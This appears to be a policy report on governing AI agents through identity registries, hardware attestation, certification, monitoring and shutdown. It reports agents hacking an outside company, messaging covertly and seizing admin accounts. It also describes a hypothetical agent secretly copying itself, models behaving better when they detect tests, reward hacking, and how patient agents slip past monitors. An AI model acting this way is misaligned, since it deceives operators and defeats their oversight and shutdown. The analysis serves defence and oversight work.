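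The firm's identity service should issue these IDs, because a deceptive agent could leave a sub-agent off any list it kept itself. The sandbox could also refuse to start a program that has no ID. Hadfield and colleagues add that agents can split into different versions, make identical copies or merge, so a registry has to track their ancestry whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Human identity systems have never had to handle this. If a faulty agent merges with another, the safest course is to treat the result as faulty too.

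### Finding every copy of a faulty model

Agent IDs are most clearly needed when a developer discovers that a model deceives its users. Suppose a registry lists two million running agents, 300,000 of which use that model. If the IDs name only each agent's user, the registry can't identify those 300,000 and has to contact every operator or suspend all two million agents. If the IDs also name the model and its version, a search finds the 300,000 immediately.

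Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry, based on a workshop in August 2026, that would give each agent a profile. The profile would list the models the agent uses, the tests those models have undergone, the company that provides the agent, the legal person it acts for and the scope of its authority.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can already find most of its customers' agents and switch the model off. The registry would help more with models that anyone can download and run, since the developer may not know where the copies are. It would also let a bank restrict agents that use the faulty model without waiting for every operator to respond. But an operator could change models without updating the profile, or lie, so a bank might want proof of what software an agent is running.

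### A record of everyone's errands

People use agents to look up medicines, write to lawyers and apply for jobs. A registry that linked this activity to named people would be valuable to criminals and intrusive governments. It could also burden people who don't use agents, because services might ask them to prove that they are human.

An agent can be bound to an identity without displaying its user's name. Chan and colleagues suggest giving identity information only to authorised parties, or revealing only that some real person is responsible. Hadfield and colleagues propose pseudonyms that work like number plates. A service would see that an agent had a responsible owner, while a neutral third party would hold the owner's name and disclose it through a legal process if the agent caused harm. Checks would also depend on the stakes. A service could ignore identity for a harmless request but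 demand more information before letting an agent open a bank account, rent AI chips or order biological materials.

This answers much of the objection, at least where the courts are trustworthy and the third party can keep its records secure. It is less reassuring in a country whose government can obtain any name it wants. The loss of privacy is also smaller for payments than for browsing or messages, because banks already know who their customers are.

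Recording users' names can deter misuse, but names are more sensitive than much of the information needed to deal with faulty agents. To find every copy of a faulty model, a registry needs the model version and instance numbers but not the users' names, so it could keep the names sealed even during a recall. Model versions also need some protection, because publishing them would help attackers choose instructions that work on a particular model.

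### Agents that never register

Criminals have little reason to register their agents, and an agent that has escaped its operator has even less. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that such an agent might run itself on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. More than half of internet traffic is already non-human, according to figures they cite from the internet company Cloudflare, so refusing every unidentified visitor is hardly practical. NIST adds that consumer services may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when the agent uses that person's password.

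Services can still demand identification for the actions that matter most. If every bank and compute provider did this, an unregistered agent could browse the web but would find it hard to rent a server in its own name. The agent might then turn to cryptocurrency, which Hadfield and colleagues describe as lacking an identity layer. They suggest training agents to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to. This should help with ordinary agents, but it depends on the agent's cooperation, which a misaligned agent may not give.

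Registration also doesn't stop an agent that breaks in instead of asking for access. Hugging Face couldn't at first identify the model behind the intrusion into its systems, and Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Agent IDs in OpenAI's network records might have shortened the search. An ID requirement at Hugging Face would not have kept the agents out, because they exploited flaws and used other people's logins.

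### Tracing the payments agent

Identity binding works well against the accounts manager if the firm records who gave each instruction as well as which agent carried it out. The manager knows that investigators can trace the forged invoice back to its author, a deterrent that works only on people.

Checking the agent's identity does little against the hijacker, because the payment comes from the firm's own agent with a valid credential. Checking the supplier's identity is more useful. If the firm accepts new bank details only in a message signed with the supplier's existing key, it will reject the false notice. The firm can also revoke the hijacked agent's access to prevent further payments, but this won't recover money already sent.

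If approval requires the finance director's physical security key, the overreaching agent can't impersonate the director unless it can obtain or use the key. Authentication therefore also helps constrain this agent. If the agent finds another way to make the payment with its own credentials, an agent ID will help the firm trace the payment and correct the fault, since the agent isn't trying to hide.

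Agent IDs and revocation can also constrain the deceptive agent if the firm and the services it uses redesign them to identify individual instances and record each instance's parent and model version. A hosting company that required an ID would have a record of the agent renting its server, and the firm could ask for a list of everything rented in its name. A copy of the agent on that server would lose access to the firm's bank when its token expired. The copy could still operate under a stolen identity or use services that don't require an ID.

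## Attestation and certification

An operator's registry entry may be wrong, and valid credentials don't prove what an agent is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued identity while running a compromised model on a machine that somebody has tampered with. Attestation addresses this with a signed report from the hardware. In certification, an auditor vouches for properties that hardware can't measure.

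### A fingerprint from the hardware

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Suppose the bank wants to know what software is sending it payment orders. In outline, the check works like this:

1. The firm loads the agent's software into the protected area. If the model runs on the same machine, the firm loads its weights too.
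2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of everything loaded. This is a hash, a short string calculated from the whole file, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash.
3. When the agent sends an order, the hardware produces a report that contains the fingerprint and a hash of the order.
4. The hardware signs the report with a key that the agent's software can't reach.
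5. The bank checks the signature against a public key from the chip maker or cloud company. It then compares the fingerprint with a list of known values, and the hash with the order it received.

If everything matches, the bank knows the order came from a machine that started with the approved software, but it still has to trust the hardware's maker. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence is only as reliable as the protected area and the list of approved values, which must be kept up to date.

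An attestation report on the software loaded at startup doesn't show whether an agent later took control of the machine. Two of OpenAI's agents took over their virtual machines in the middle of a task, and such a report would still have been accurate.

When a firm rents its model over the internet, as most do, the firm's hardware can fingerprint the harness but not the model, which runs on the AI company's computers. The AI company could attest its own machines. *AI Identity* (2026) describes another method, SVIP, which attests that a particular model produced a particular output.

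### Proof that a safeguard ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used attestation to show that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a program that checks what an agent writes or does. The guardrail's code is public, so anyone can compute its expected fingerprint. The developer's prompts and other private parts of the agent stay secret inside the protected area.

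The researchers then tried to defeat the check by altering the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed report 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times. The check caught every change. Responses took 25% to 38% longer. The computer cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, which is still a trivial sum for a firm that pays suppliers.

The guardrail itself was much less reliable than the proof that it had run. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, caught only 54% of the unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public code and look for ways to fool the guardrail. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising proof of a guardrail as proof of safety.

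### What an auditor can vouch for

A certificate is a signed statement about an agent from an auditor who has examined it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certificate could state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles sensitive information. A bank would need to check that the certificate is genuine, that it belongs to the agent the bank is dealing with, and that the auditor hasn't withdrawn it.

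The claims that a bank might want differ greatly in how well anyone can support them.

Some properties of an agent can be proven today, provided the hardware is sound, including which model it runs, which permissions its software enforces and whether a particular monitor is connected. These are facts about the agent's set-up, so a machine can measure them or an auditor can inspect them.

Claims about behaviour can only be tested. Suppose an auditor gives the payments agent 1,000 forged invoices and it pays none of them. If real forgeries resemble the auditor's, the auditor can be 95% confident that the agent would pay fewer than 3 in 1,000. That rate may be excellent for one firm, but if 10,000 firms each run a copy and receive one forgery a month, together they could still make up to 30 bad payments a month.

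Nobody can yet prove that an agent will never act against its operator. Machine-checked proofs for ordinary software require a precise rule for the program to follow, but nobody has a precise rule for loyalty or a way to derive one from a model's weights. Chan and colleagues advise that a certificate include only claims people can feasibly know, because stronger claims would give a false sense of security.

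### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured what these checks add when agents from different organisations work together. Their system has five layers:

- **Identity** requires every request to carry a signature made with the agent's private key.
- **Trust** checks that a recognised organisation issued the agent's certificate, and that the certificate is still valid.
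- **Attestation** compares the agent's model, its approved tool and its system prompt (its standing instructions) with the approved versions.
- **Policy** checks each time an agent reads or writes a database record. For example, it stops an agent from changing another organisation's records.
- **Accountability** keeps a signed log of what the agents did. It blocks nothing.

Nguyen and Husain built eight simulated organisations, each with five agents doing university office work such as admissions and financial aid. They devised 14 attacks, which took place within and between two of the organisations. They wrote five versions of each attack and ran every version three times on each of five models. A panel of AI models judged whether each attack had failed.

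The layers raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The average hides a sharp divide between attackers who lack valid papers and those who have them:

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all layers on |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Different model secretly swapped in | 0% | 100% |
| Agent's standing instructions rewritten | 27% | 100% |
| Compromised agent | 44% | 67% |
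| Malicious insider | 96% | 81% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% |
| Collusion between agents | 31% | 32% |

Without any defence, the outsider failed only when the model happened to refuse. Once the system required proof of identity, the outsider failed every time. The swapped model shows why attestation is useful. The replacement did its job, so the swap could be detected only by comparing the replacement with the approved model.

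The last four rows barely depend on the checks. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points there as noise, so the fall for the insider doesn't mean the layers made matters worse, and the rise for the compromised agent isn't good evidence that they helped. In the collusion attack, a single request combines private data from two offices. Honest tasks sometimes do the same, so a rule against such requests would block those tasks too. The log flags these requests for a person to review.

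None of the simulated agents had aims of its own. The compromised agent, for instance, was following an instruction to override its role. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about misalignment, but those four rows are probably the most relevant, because a misaligned agent has valid credentials from the time it is deployed.

The results at the top of the table also call for some caution, since the models were old and mostly small. In addition, the attestation layer ran as ordinary software beside the agents, without special hardware, so it couldn't have caught a compromised machine that reported false values.

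### The approved model may be the problem

The payments agent that secretly rents a server would pass attestation because it is the approved model. If it acquired its aims in training, the approved fingerprint belongs to a deceptive model, and every copy of that model will match it.

Attestation detects changes made to a model after approval. If an employee secretly retrains the model to favour one supplier, the weights change and so does their fingerprint. Attestation doesn't reveal whether the model was already deceptive when the developer put it on the approved list, so catching that depends heavily on whoever tested the model beforehand.

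One response is to attest actions as well as software. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system called AEGIS for agents on scientific supercomputers. AEGIS derives limits from an agent's authorised job, attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within them, and looks for patterns across agents that share the machines. This should catch much overreach, but a small rent payment recorded as a software expense might still look like part of a payments agent's job.

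### Models that recognise tests

A behavioural certificate relies on an agent acting in a test as it would at work, but current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. These scores measure how well a model can spot a test when asked, not how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested.

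Experiments suggest that models behave differently when they suspect a test. In 2025, Anthropic found internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented a situation as fake or suspicious. When its researchers suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved more often in some cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw covert behaviour increase when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decrease when they introduced the idea that it was in a test.

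Laboratories and their testers have begun to discount good results for this reason. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out awareness of testing as a partial explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Anthropic then withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios, so it didn't trust the results to represent real emergencies (quoted in Willison, 2025).

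The problem had grown by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's finding that the model wrote about being tested in 41.1% of samples at very high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The earlier GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% of samples at very high effort. GPT-6 Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo didn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because of this awareness and because it had only three days for its tests.

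Counting only what models write probably understates how often they recognise a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In some records, the model internally represented the situation as a test, never mentioned it and behaved well. In others, it took an unauthorised action because it believed the environment was fake. A failed test can therefore mislead too, though Anthropic's incidents over the summer are a good reason not to excuse such failures. The company accepts that "a sufficiently clever model" might fool its assessments.

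Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity also appeared to differ between tests and real use, but as of June 2026 Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects" from awareness of being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and found that GPT-6 Astra took about half as many seriously misaligned actions as its predecessor. The gap remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had written about being tested.

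Replaying real work is a sensible basis for a certificate because the tasks weren't invented for a test. But GPT-6 Astra wrote about being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records. An auditor could also watch the agent during its first months of real work, and state in the certificate which version was tested, when, and how often it seemed to notice it was being tested.

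A certificate built this way would be useful for overreaching agents, because they take shortcuts whenever a task is hard, and often do so in tests. A clean record is much weaker evidence about a deceptive agent, which has a reason to behave best when it thinks someone is checking.

### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong websites

A website's trust certificate should raise a customer's confidence only if trustworthy applicants are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones (Edelman, 2009, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*).

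A hypothetical example shows how a test for deception could fail this condition. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents are deceptive, and 95% of the other 980 pass, because even well-behaved agents sometimes make mistakes. If half the deceptive agents also pass, the certified group contains 931 good agents and 10 deceptive ones, so the share of deceptive agents falls from 2% to about 1.1%. But if every deceptive agent recognises the test and passes, 20 of the 951 certified agents are deceptive, or 2.1%, which is slightly higher than the share before certification.

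TRUSTe was the best-known company offering a privacy seal, a badge that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically tested sites for spam, spyware and scams. Edelman reported that 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

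TRUSTe was paid by the websites it certified, so high standards would have driven customers away. It relied heavily on what the sites reported about themselves. It had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and none of 3,416 complaints led it to require a change. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate and could get one fairly easily.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study. It said that its checks were rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed, and that every certified site had to make changes first. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor's criteria for a bad site didn't exactly match TRUSTe's rules. Still, BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, appeared to identify better sites, which suggests that lax checking was at least part of the problem.

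An auditor of AI agents could easily end up in TRUSTe's position, because AI companies would choose and pay the auditor and their customers would have no good way to judge its work. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising certifiers and requiring them to be open about their methods. It would also help if someone other than the AI company chose the auditor. Attestation is less exposed to this problem because comparing two fingerprints requires no judgement, but somebody still has to decide which fingerprints belong on the approved list.

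### Locked weights and lists of approved agents

Attestation may be most useful for verifying the safeguards around a model. In OpenAI's July tests, agents ran without the automatic review that comes with the company's products. A developer could keep a model's weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine whose attestation shows that a monitor is connected. The model then couldn't start without the monitor, whatever its aims. The attestation would show only that the monitor was running, not how well it detects misbehavior.

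Attestation could also help when one company depends on another's settings. An open internet connection at an outside tester led to Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic could request a signed report of network settings from such a tester's machines before each run. That would work only if the software being measured controlled the connection.

A bank can screen out altered copies of a model much more reliably with a list of approved models than with a list of faulty ones. Changing a single weight gives a model a new fingerprint that won't be on either list, so the bank would refuse the altered copy only if it required models to be on the approved list. An exact copy of an approved model on a rented server would still match, so the bank has to check the whole set-up, including the operator, the harness and the monitor. Every legitimate update also needs a new entry, which will be a nuisance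 for small firms that modify their own agents.

### The payments agent under attestation

If an accounts manager submits a forged invoice, attestation does little to stop the payment, because the agent that pays it is running exactly as approved. Attestation would detect the change if the manager rewrote the agent's standing instructions to skip the usual checks.

The fingerprint does equally little to stop the hijacker, because the false notice about a supplier's bank details arrives in an invoice, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. However, the firm can prove to its bank that the agent runs behind software that takes account numbers only from the supplier register, and that software stops the diverted payment.

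Attestation constrains the overreaching agent in the same indirect way. It shows that the approval limit and narrow permissions are switched on, and these keep the agent from approving the $60,000 payment. Attestation designed for misuse needs little change to do this. A behavioural certificate would have to be rebuilt around real tasks, and would then give the firm some idea of how often the agent ignores a barrier.

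The deceptive agent passes attestation and may well earn an excellent certificate. Attestation constrains it mainly when it tries to copy itself to another server. If the hosting company and the bank both require an approved set-up, a copy on the secret server will fail the check because it isn't running in one and can't forge the hardware's signature. The original would still match its fingerprint every morning while it kept paying suppliers on time.

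## Monitoring and emergency shutdown

The firm has to monitor what an agent does to find out whether it has rented a server for itself. A fingerprint shows only which model the agent is running, so it can't reveal this if the agent is still running the approved model. The firm also needs a way to stop the agent and any copies.

### Requests, actions, machines and reasons

Developers and operators can monitor users' requests, agents' actions, activity on machines and networks, and models' chains of thought.

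Filters that screen users' requests for harmful ones are suited to misuse, because a person has to ask for the harm. Developers can also ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters.

Logs of an agent's work can record every payment, changed file and tool call (a request by the agent to use a tool). A person or another model can review the logs for bad acts by comparing them with the job the agent was given. This works the same way whether a fraudster or the agent itself intended the act.

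Security software on machines and networks also looks for harmful actions, but with much less context. It can detect one computer trying to connect to hundreds of others, or an unexpected new administrator account. It usually can't determine whether a person, a virus or an agent is responsible.

A chain-of-thought monitor checks an agent's written reasoning for signs that it plans to misbehave. Before approving the $60,000 invoice, the payments agent might write that the finance director is on a flight and that a login in the shared folder would get the payment through. A monitor could flag that reasoning before the agent uses the login.

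| Target of monitoring | Looks for | Forged invoice | Diverted payment | $60,000 approval | Secret server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | A bad request | Only if the manager's wording gives the fraud away | No, the user is honest | No, the request is proper | No, nobody asked for it |
| Agents' actions | A bad act | Yes, if payments to new suppliers get a second look | Yes, if a changed account number does | Yes | Only if someone queries small payments |
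| Machines and networks | A bad act | No | No | Perhaps, as an odd login | Perhaps, as traffic to an unknown server |
| Chain of thought | A bad reason | No, the agent believes the invoice | Perhaps, if the agent remarks on the change | Probably | Only if the agent writes its plans down |

### A spying campaign made of ordinary requests

Account monitoring has stopped serious misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

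The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

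A filter that judged each request separately had little to detect. The duration of the activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, several per second, a rate no human user could match. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and warned affected organisations.

Attackers have adapted since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every kind of attacker investigated, from state agencies to individuals, now uses the same method. Anyone can download software that does much of the coordinating. In one case, criminals stole a company's API key, a secret string used to charge requests to a customer's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account in such a case cuts off the victim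 as well as the thief. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products were detecting its malicious software, and rebuild the software whenever it was detected.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, though better detection may account for some of the rise. The number of hacking techniques a user asked about was a poor guide to danger. The group behind the 2025 campaign used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, but it stood out because its software linked the techniques into a long attack that needed few human decisions.

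Anthropic is developing ways to detect long autonomous sequences of actions. This is the part of misuse monitoring most likely to help with misaligned agents, because a chain of break-ins looks much the same in the records whether or not a person ordered it. Banning a customer works only against human misuse, since it doesn't change the model.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

When its agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a test, OpenAI had no customer account to ban. The company was relying mainly on security tools that look for intruders on its network. According to OpenAI, staff had several chances to notice what the agents were doing.

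Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about something scanning the research network. The responders traced the scan to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route through the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

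The next alert came on 5 July, after the store had crashed. This time the responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the store, and they took it offline. Eight days after their own responders had identified the message board, the leaders of incident response still didn't know about it or grasp why communication between agents mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI did not detect the break-in while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack through an alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, about new activity inside its own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part only from Hugging Face.

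In June, the security tool detected a suspicious scan and people found the cause, but the scan's meaning was misjudged. One likely reason is the setting. A network scan in an office suggests an intruder, but in a test of hacking skill it looks like an agent doing its assigned task. Software that monitors machines can't tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking, because the two produce similar traffic, so somebody has to know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

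### Safeguards that were switched off

OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the filters, instructions and automatic review that come with its products. It had also focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on agents that staff used for programming, and monitored research tests less.

Only some of these omissions were necessary. A filter that refuses hacking requests would ruin a test of hacking, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person needn't change the result until that person intervenes. Developers can therefore switch off the safeguards that block an agent and still keep monitoring it.

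OpenAI later tested the missing safeguards and found that the filters would have flagged the agents' output as unsafe. This is weak evidence, because the filters would presumably also have flagged an honest attempt at the same hacking task.

The product instructions and software did much better and could reduce attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline rate. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. The number of agents also still matters, because the figure is relative to the baseline. If 20% of agents misbehaved at baseline, up to 0.2% might still do so, or about two out of 1,200. Even that many could be a problem when agents share what they find.

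In automatic review, a second model examines any action that needs special permissions before the agent carries it out, and can block the action or ask the user. OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of some of the agents involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. However, a replay can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. These models were trained to be persistent, and some would probably have tried another way.

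The strongest result concerns chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI says that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the models wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the system after the incident, when it knew which behaviour to look for. A page also works only if someone acts on it. People received the alert of 27 June two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

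METR and Redwood Research put the older system through a more rigorous test over three weeks in July and August. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards.

### Reading a model's reasons

OpenAI also traced where the behaviour had come from by searching old chains of thought in the records of millions of training and testing runs. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it for the correct answer.

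A monitor running at the time could have shown this trend before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Finding bad behavior in training also takes less work than containing it later, because the developer can fix the task that rewards it.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning depends on the model writing down its real reasons. OpenAI's agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and seemed to give little thought to anyone reading their reasoning. An agent with something to hide from people might write less. Anthropic found that Claude can internally represent a situation as a test without mentioning it. Developers could make this worse by training a model to avoid incriminating sentences, because the model might learn to omit those sentences while still carrying out the plan.

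Chain-of-thought monitoring currently works very well against overreach, but its value against deception is uncertain. An incriminating chain of thought is well worth acting on, while a clean one is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

### The odds of catching a patient agent

A monitor can miss most bad acts and still catch an agent that commits many of them. If a monitor catches each act with probability *r*, it misses one act with probability 1 − *r*. It misses *k* independent acts in a row with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. So the chance of catching at least one is:

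1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*

Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, The Decoder reported. The deceptive payments agent makes eight monthly rent payments. The difference in the odds is enormous:

| Number of bad acts | Monitor catches 0.1% of acts | Monitor catches 1% | Monitor catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 17,600 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

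Even a poor monitor will almost certainly detect an impatient agent. To have a 50% chance of catching the patient one, the firm needs a monitor with a more than 8% chance of detecting each rent payment. That is hard when the payment looks like any other software subscription.

The formula also assumes that each act gives the monitor an independent chance to catch the agent. If each of those 17,600 actions had given OpenAI's monitoring even a 0.1% independent chance of revealing the break-in, the probability of missing it every time would have been about one in 44 million. So the monitoring must have had a blind spot, a kind of act that it would miss however often the act occurred.

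Suppose there is a one in five chance that a monitor can't recognise an agent's method. The chance of catching the agent then never rises above 80%, even after a million acts. Running 1,000 copies of the agent doesn't raise that limit if they all use the same method, because a monitor that can't recognise the method will miss every copy.

A second monitor that fails in different circumstances can cover the first one's blind spots. If each monitor has a one-in-five chance of failing, and the causes are unrelated, both will fail only one time in 25. A payment log and a network sensor come fairly close to this independence because they rely on different evidence, but two copies of the same model reading the same log are far from independent.

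Old records also help catch patient agents. A monitor that the firm buys in August can read everything the agent has done since January, so once someone works out what to look for, it can find eight months of small payments in an afternoon. Models have tried to falsify records of their own work, so operators must keep logs where agents can't write to them. The monitor needs similar protection. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

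### The price of a false alarm

A developer could catch more misbehaviour by lowering the monitor's threshold for raising an alarm, but honest agents would then set it off more often too. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and ten of them involve serious misbehaviour. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 honest tasks. Each day staff receive nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour days. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, so after a few weeks staff will expect each new alarm to be false.

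A second, more careful model can review the alarms before people do. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps eight of the nine real ones, staff have 58 alarms a day to review, about ten hours' work, but the system misses one more real case.

False alarms also affect customers. Security professionals ask for much the same help as criminals, because testing a system's defences resembles attacking it. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic now blocks clearly prohibited requests, such as those to develop ransomware, in real time on its most capable models. It sends riskier requests with legitimate uses through a verification programme so that defenders can keep working. Verifying customers makes misuse filters more accurate, but it doesn't constrain an agent that misbehaves while working for a verified, honest customer.

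Pausing an agent usually does less harm than banning a person. A customer banned by mistake loses access to a service and may have no quick way to appeal, whereas pausing a payments agent by mistake for an hour only delays its payments by an hour. Operators can therefore suspend agents much more readily than companies suspend customers, provided that people can take over any work that can't wait.

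### Who can stop an agent, and how fast

Several parties could stop the payments agent. The firm can end its process and cancel its credentials. The bank can freeze the account, and the company that supplies the model can stop answering the agent's requests. These measures all work from outside the agent, so unlike an instruction to stop, they don't depend on the agent complying.

The firm should decide in advance who may stop the agent without asking anyone. If only the finance director can stop it, nobody can do so while the director is on a long flight. A clerk who sees a strange payment at nine in the evening should be able to suspend the agent immediately, and someone more senior can decide in the morning whether to restart it.

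OpenAI's response in July shows how much work a full shutdown can involve. OpenAI gives these main steps:

- **19 July:** Responders began stopping the active runs of the hacking test.
- **20 July:** They blocked the test from running at all, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also cut off the research environment's outbound network access.
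- **23 July:** Staff reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped, and locked down the weights.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
- **29 July:** It found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which was still in light use.

Stopping the runs took much less time than finding everything connected with them. The last checkpoint turned up six days after staff had reported the family shut down. A developer can't stop a copy it has lost track of, so emergency shutdown requires an up-to-date list of running models.

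The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the test until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of another machine.

OpenAI has since set stricter rules for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the 19 July alert, the test would have stopped by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

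The more important change is that a test now stops unless somebody can give a sufficient reason to continue. On 27 June, nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop the test, so it went on. The new rule makes the response depend less on a tired person's guess about what an agent is doing.

An hour is still too long for some kinds of harm. The theft from Binance took minutes, and a payments agent could empty an account even faster. In these cases the first stop has to be automatic. For example, a bank can freeze the account when payments exceed the daily cap. OpenAI is working on software that will end a test if the person it pages doesn't answer quickly. The company is also building a tool to halt tests company-wide by type of agent or task.

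### Agents that resist

Switching off a program is simple if the program doesn't interfere. Semafor objects that a clever model might know that people could switch it off, and might hide its motives, disable the switch or copy itself elsewhere. Semafor also says that models have already been caught trying all three.

An operator can deal with the second of these by putting the switch on a separate system, with separate credentials and no connection to the agent's sandbox. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over parts of the company's own infrastructure, so a switch that relies on the same infrastructure may be much weaker than it looks. Operators should also rehearse a shutdown while the agent is behaving well, when a failure would do no harm.

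Copies of an agent are harder to shut down. Ending the process at the firm does not stop a copy running on a rented server, and the firm may not know that the server exists. The hosting company can stop the copy, but only after someone has found it and persuaded the company to act. If a model's weights are free to download, nobody can recall the model.

Hidden motives defeat the switch in a simpler way, because nobody presses it. Shutdown can be no better than the monitoring that prompts it.

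### The AI Kill Switch Act

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), US law doesn't require AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and the Department of Commerce had to use an export law, "awkwardly", to shut down two of Anthropic's models over their hacking abilities. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July to fill the gap.

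The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. It would cover a system only if its training used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, the developer offers it to others, and the developer earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

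The department could order a company to slow or stop a system once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
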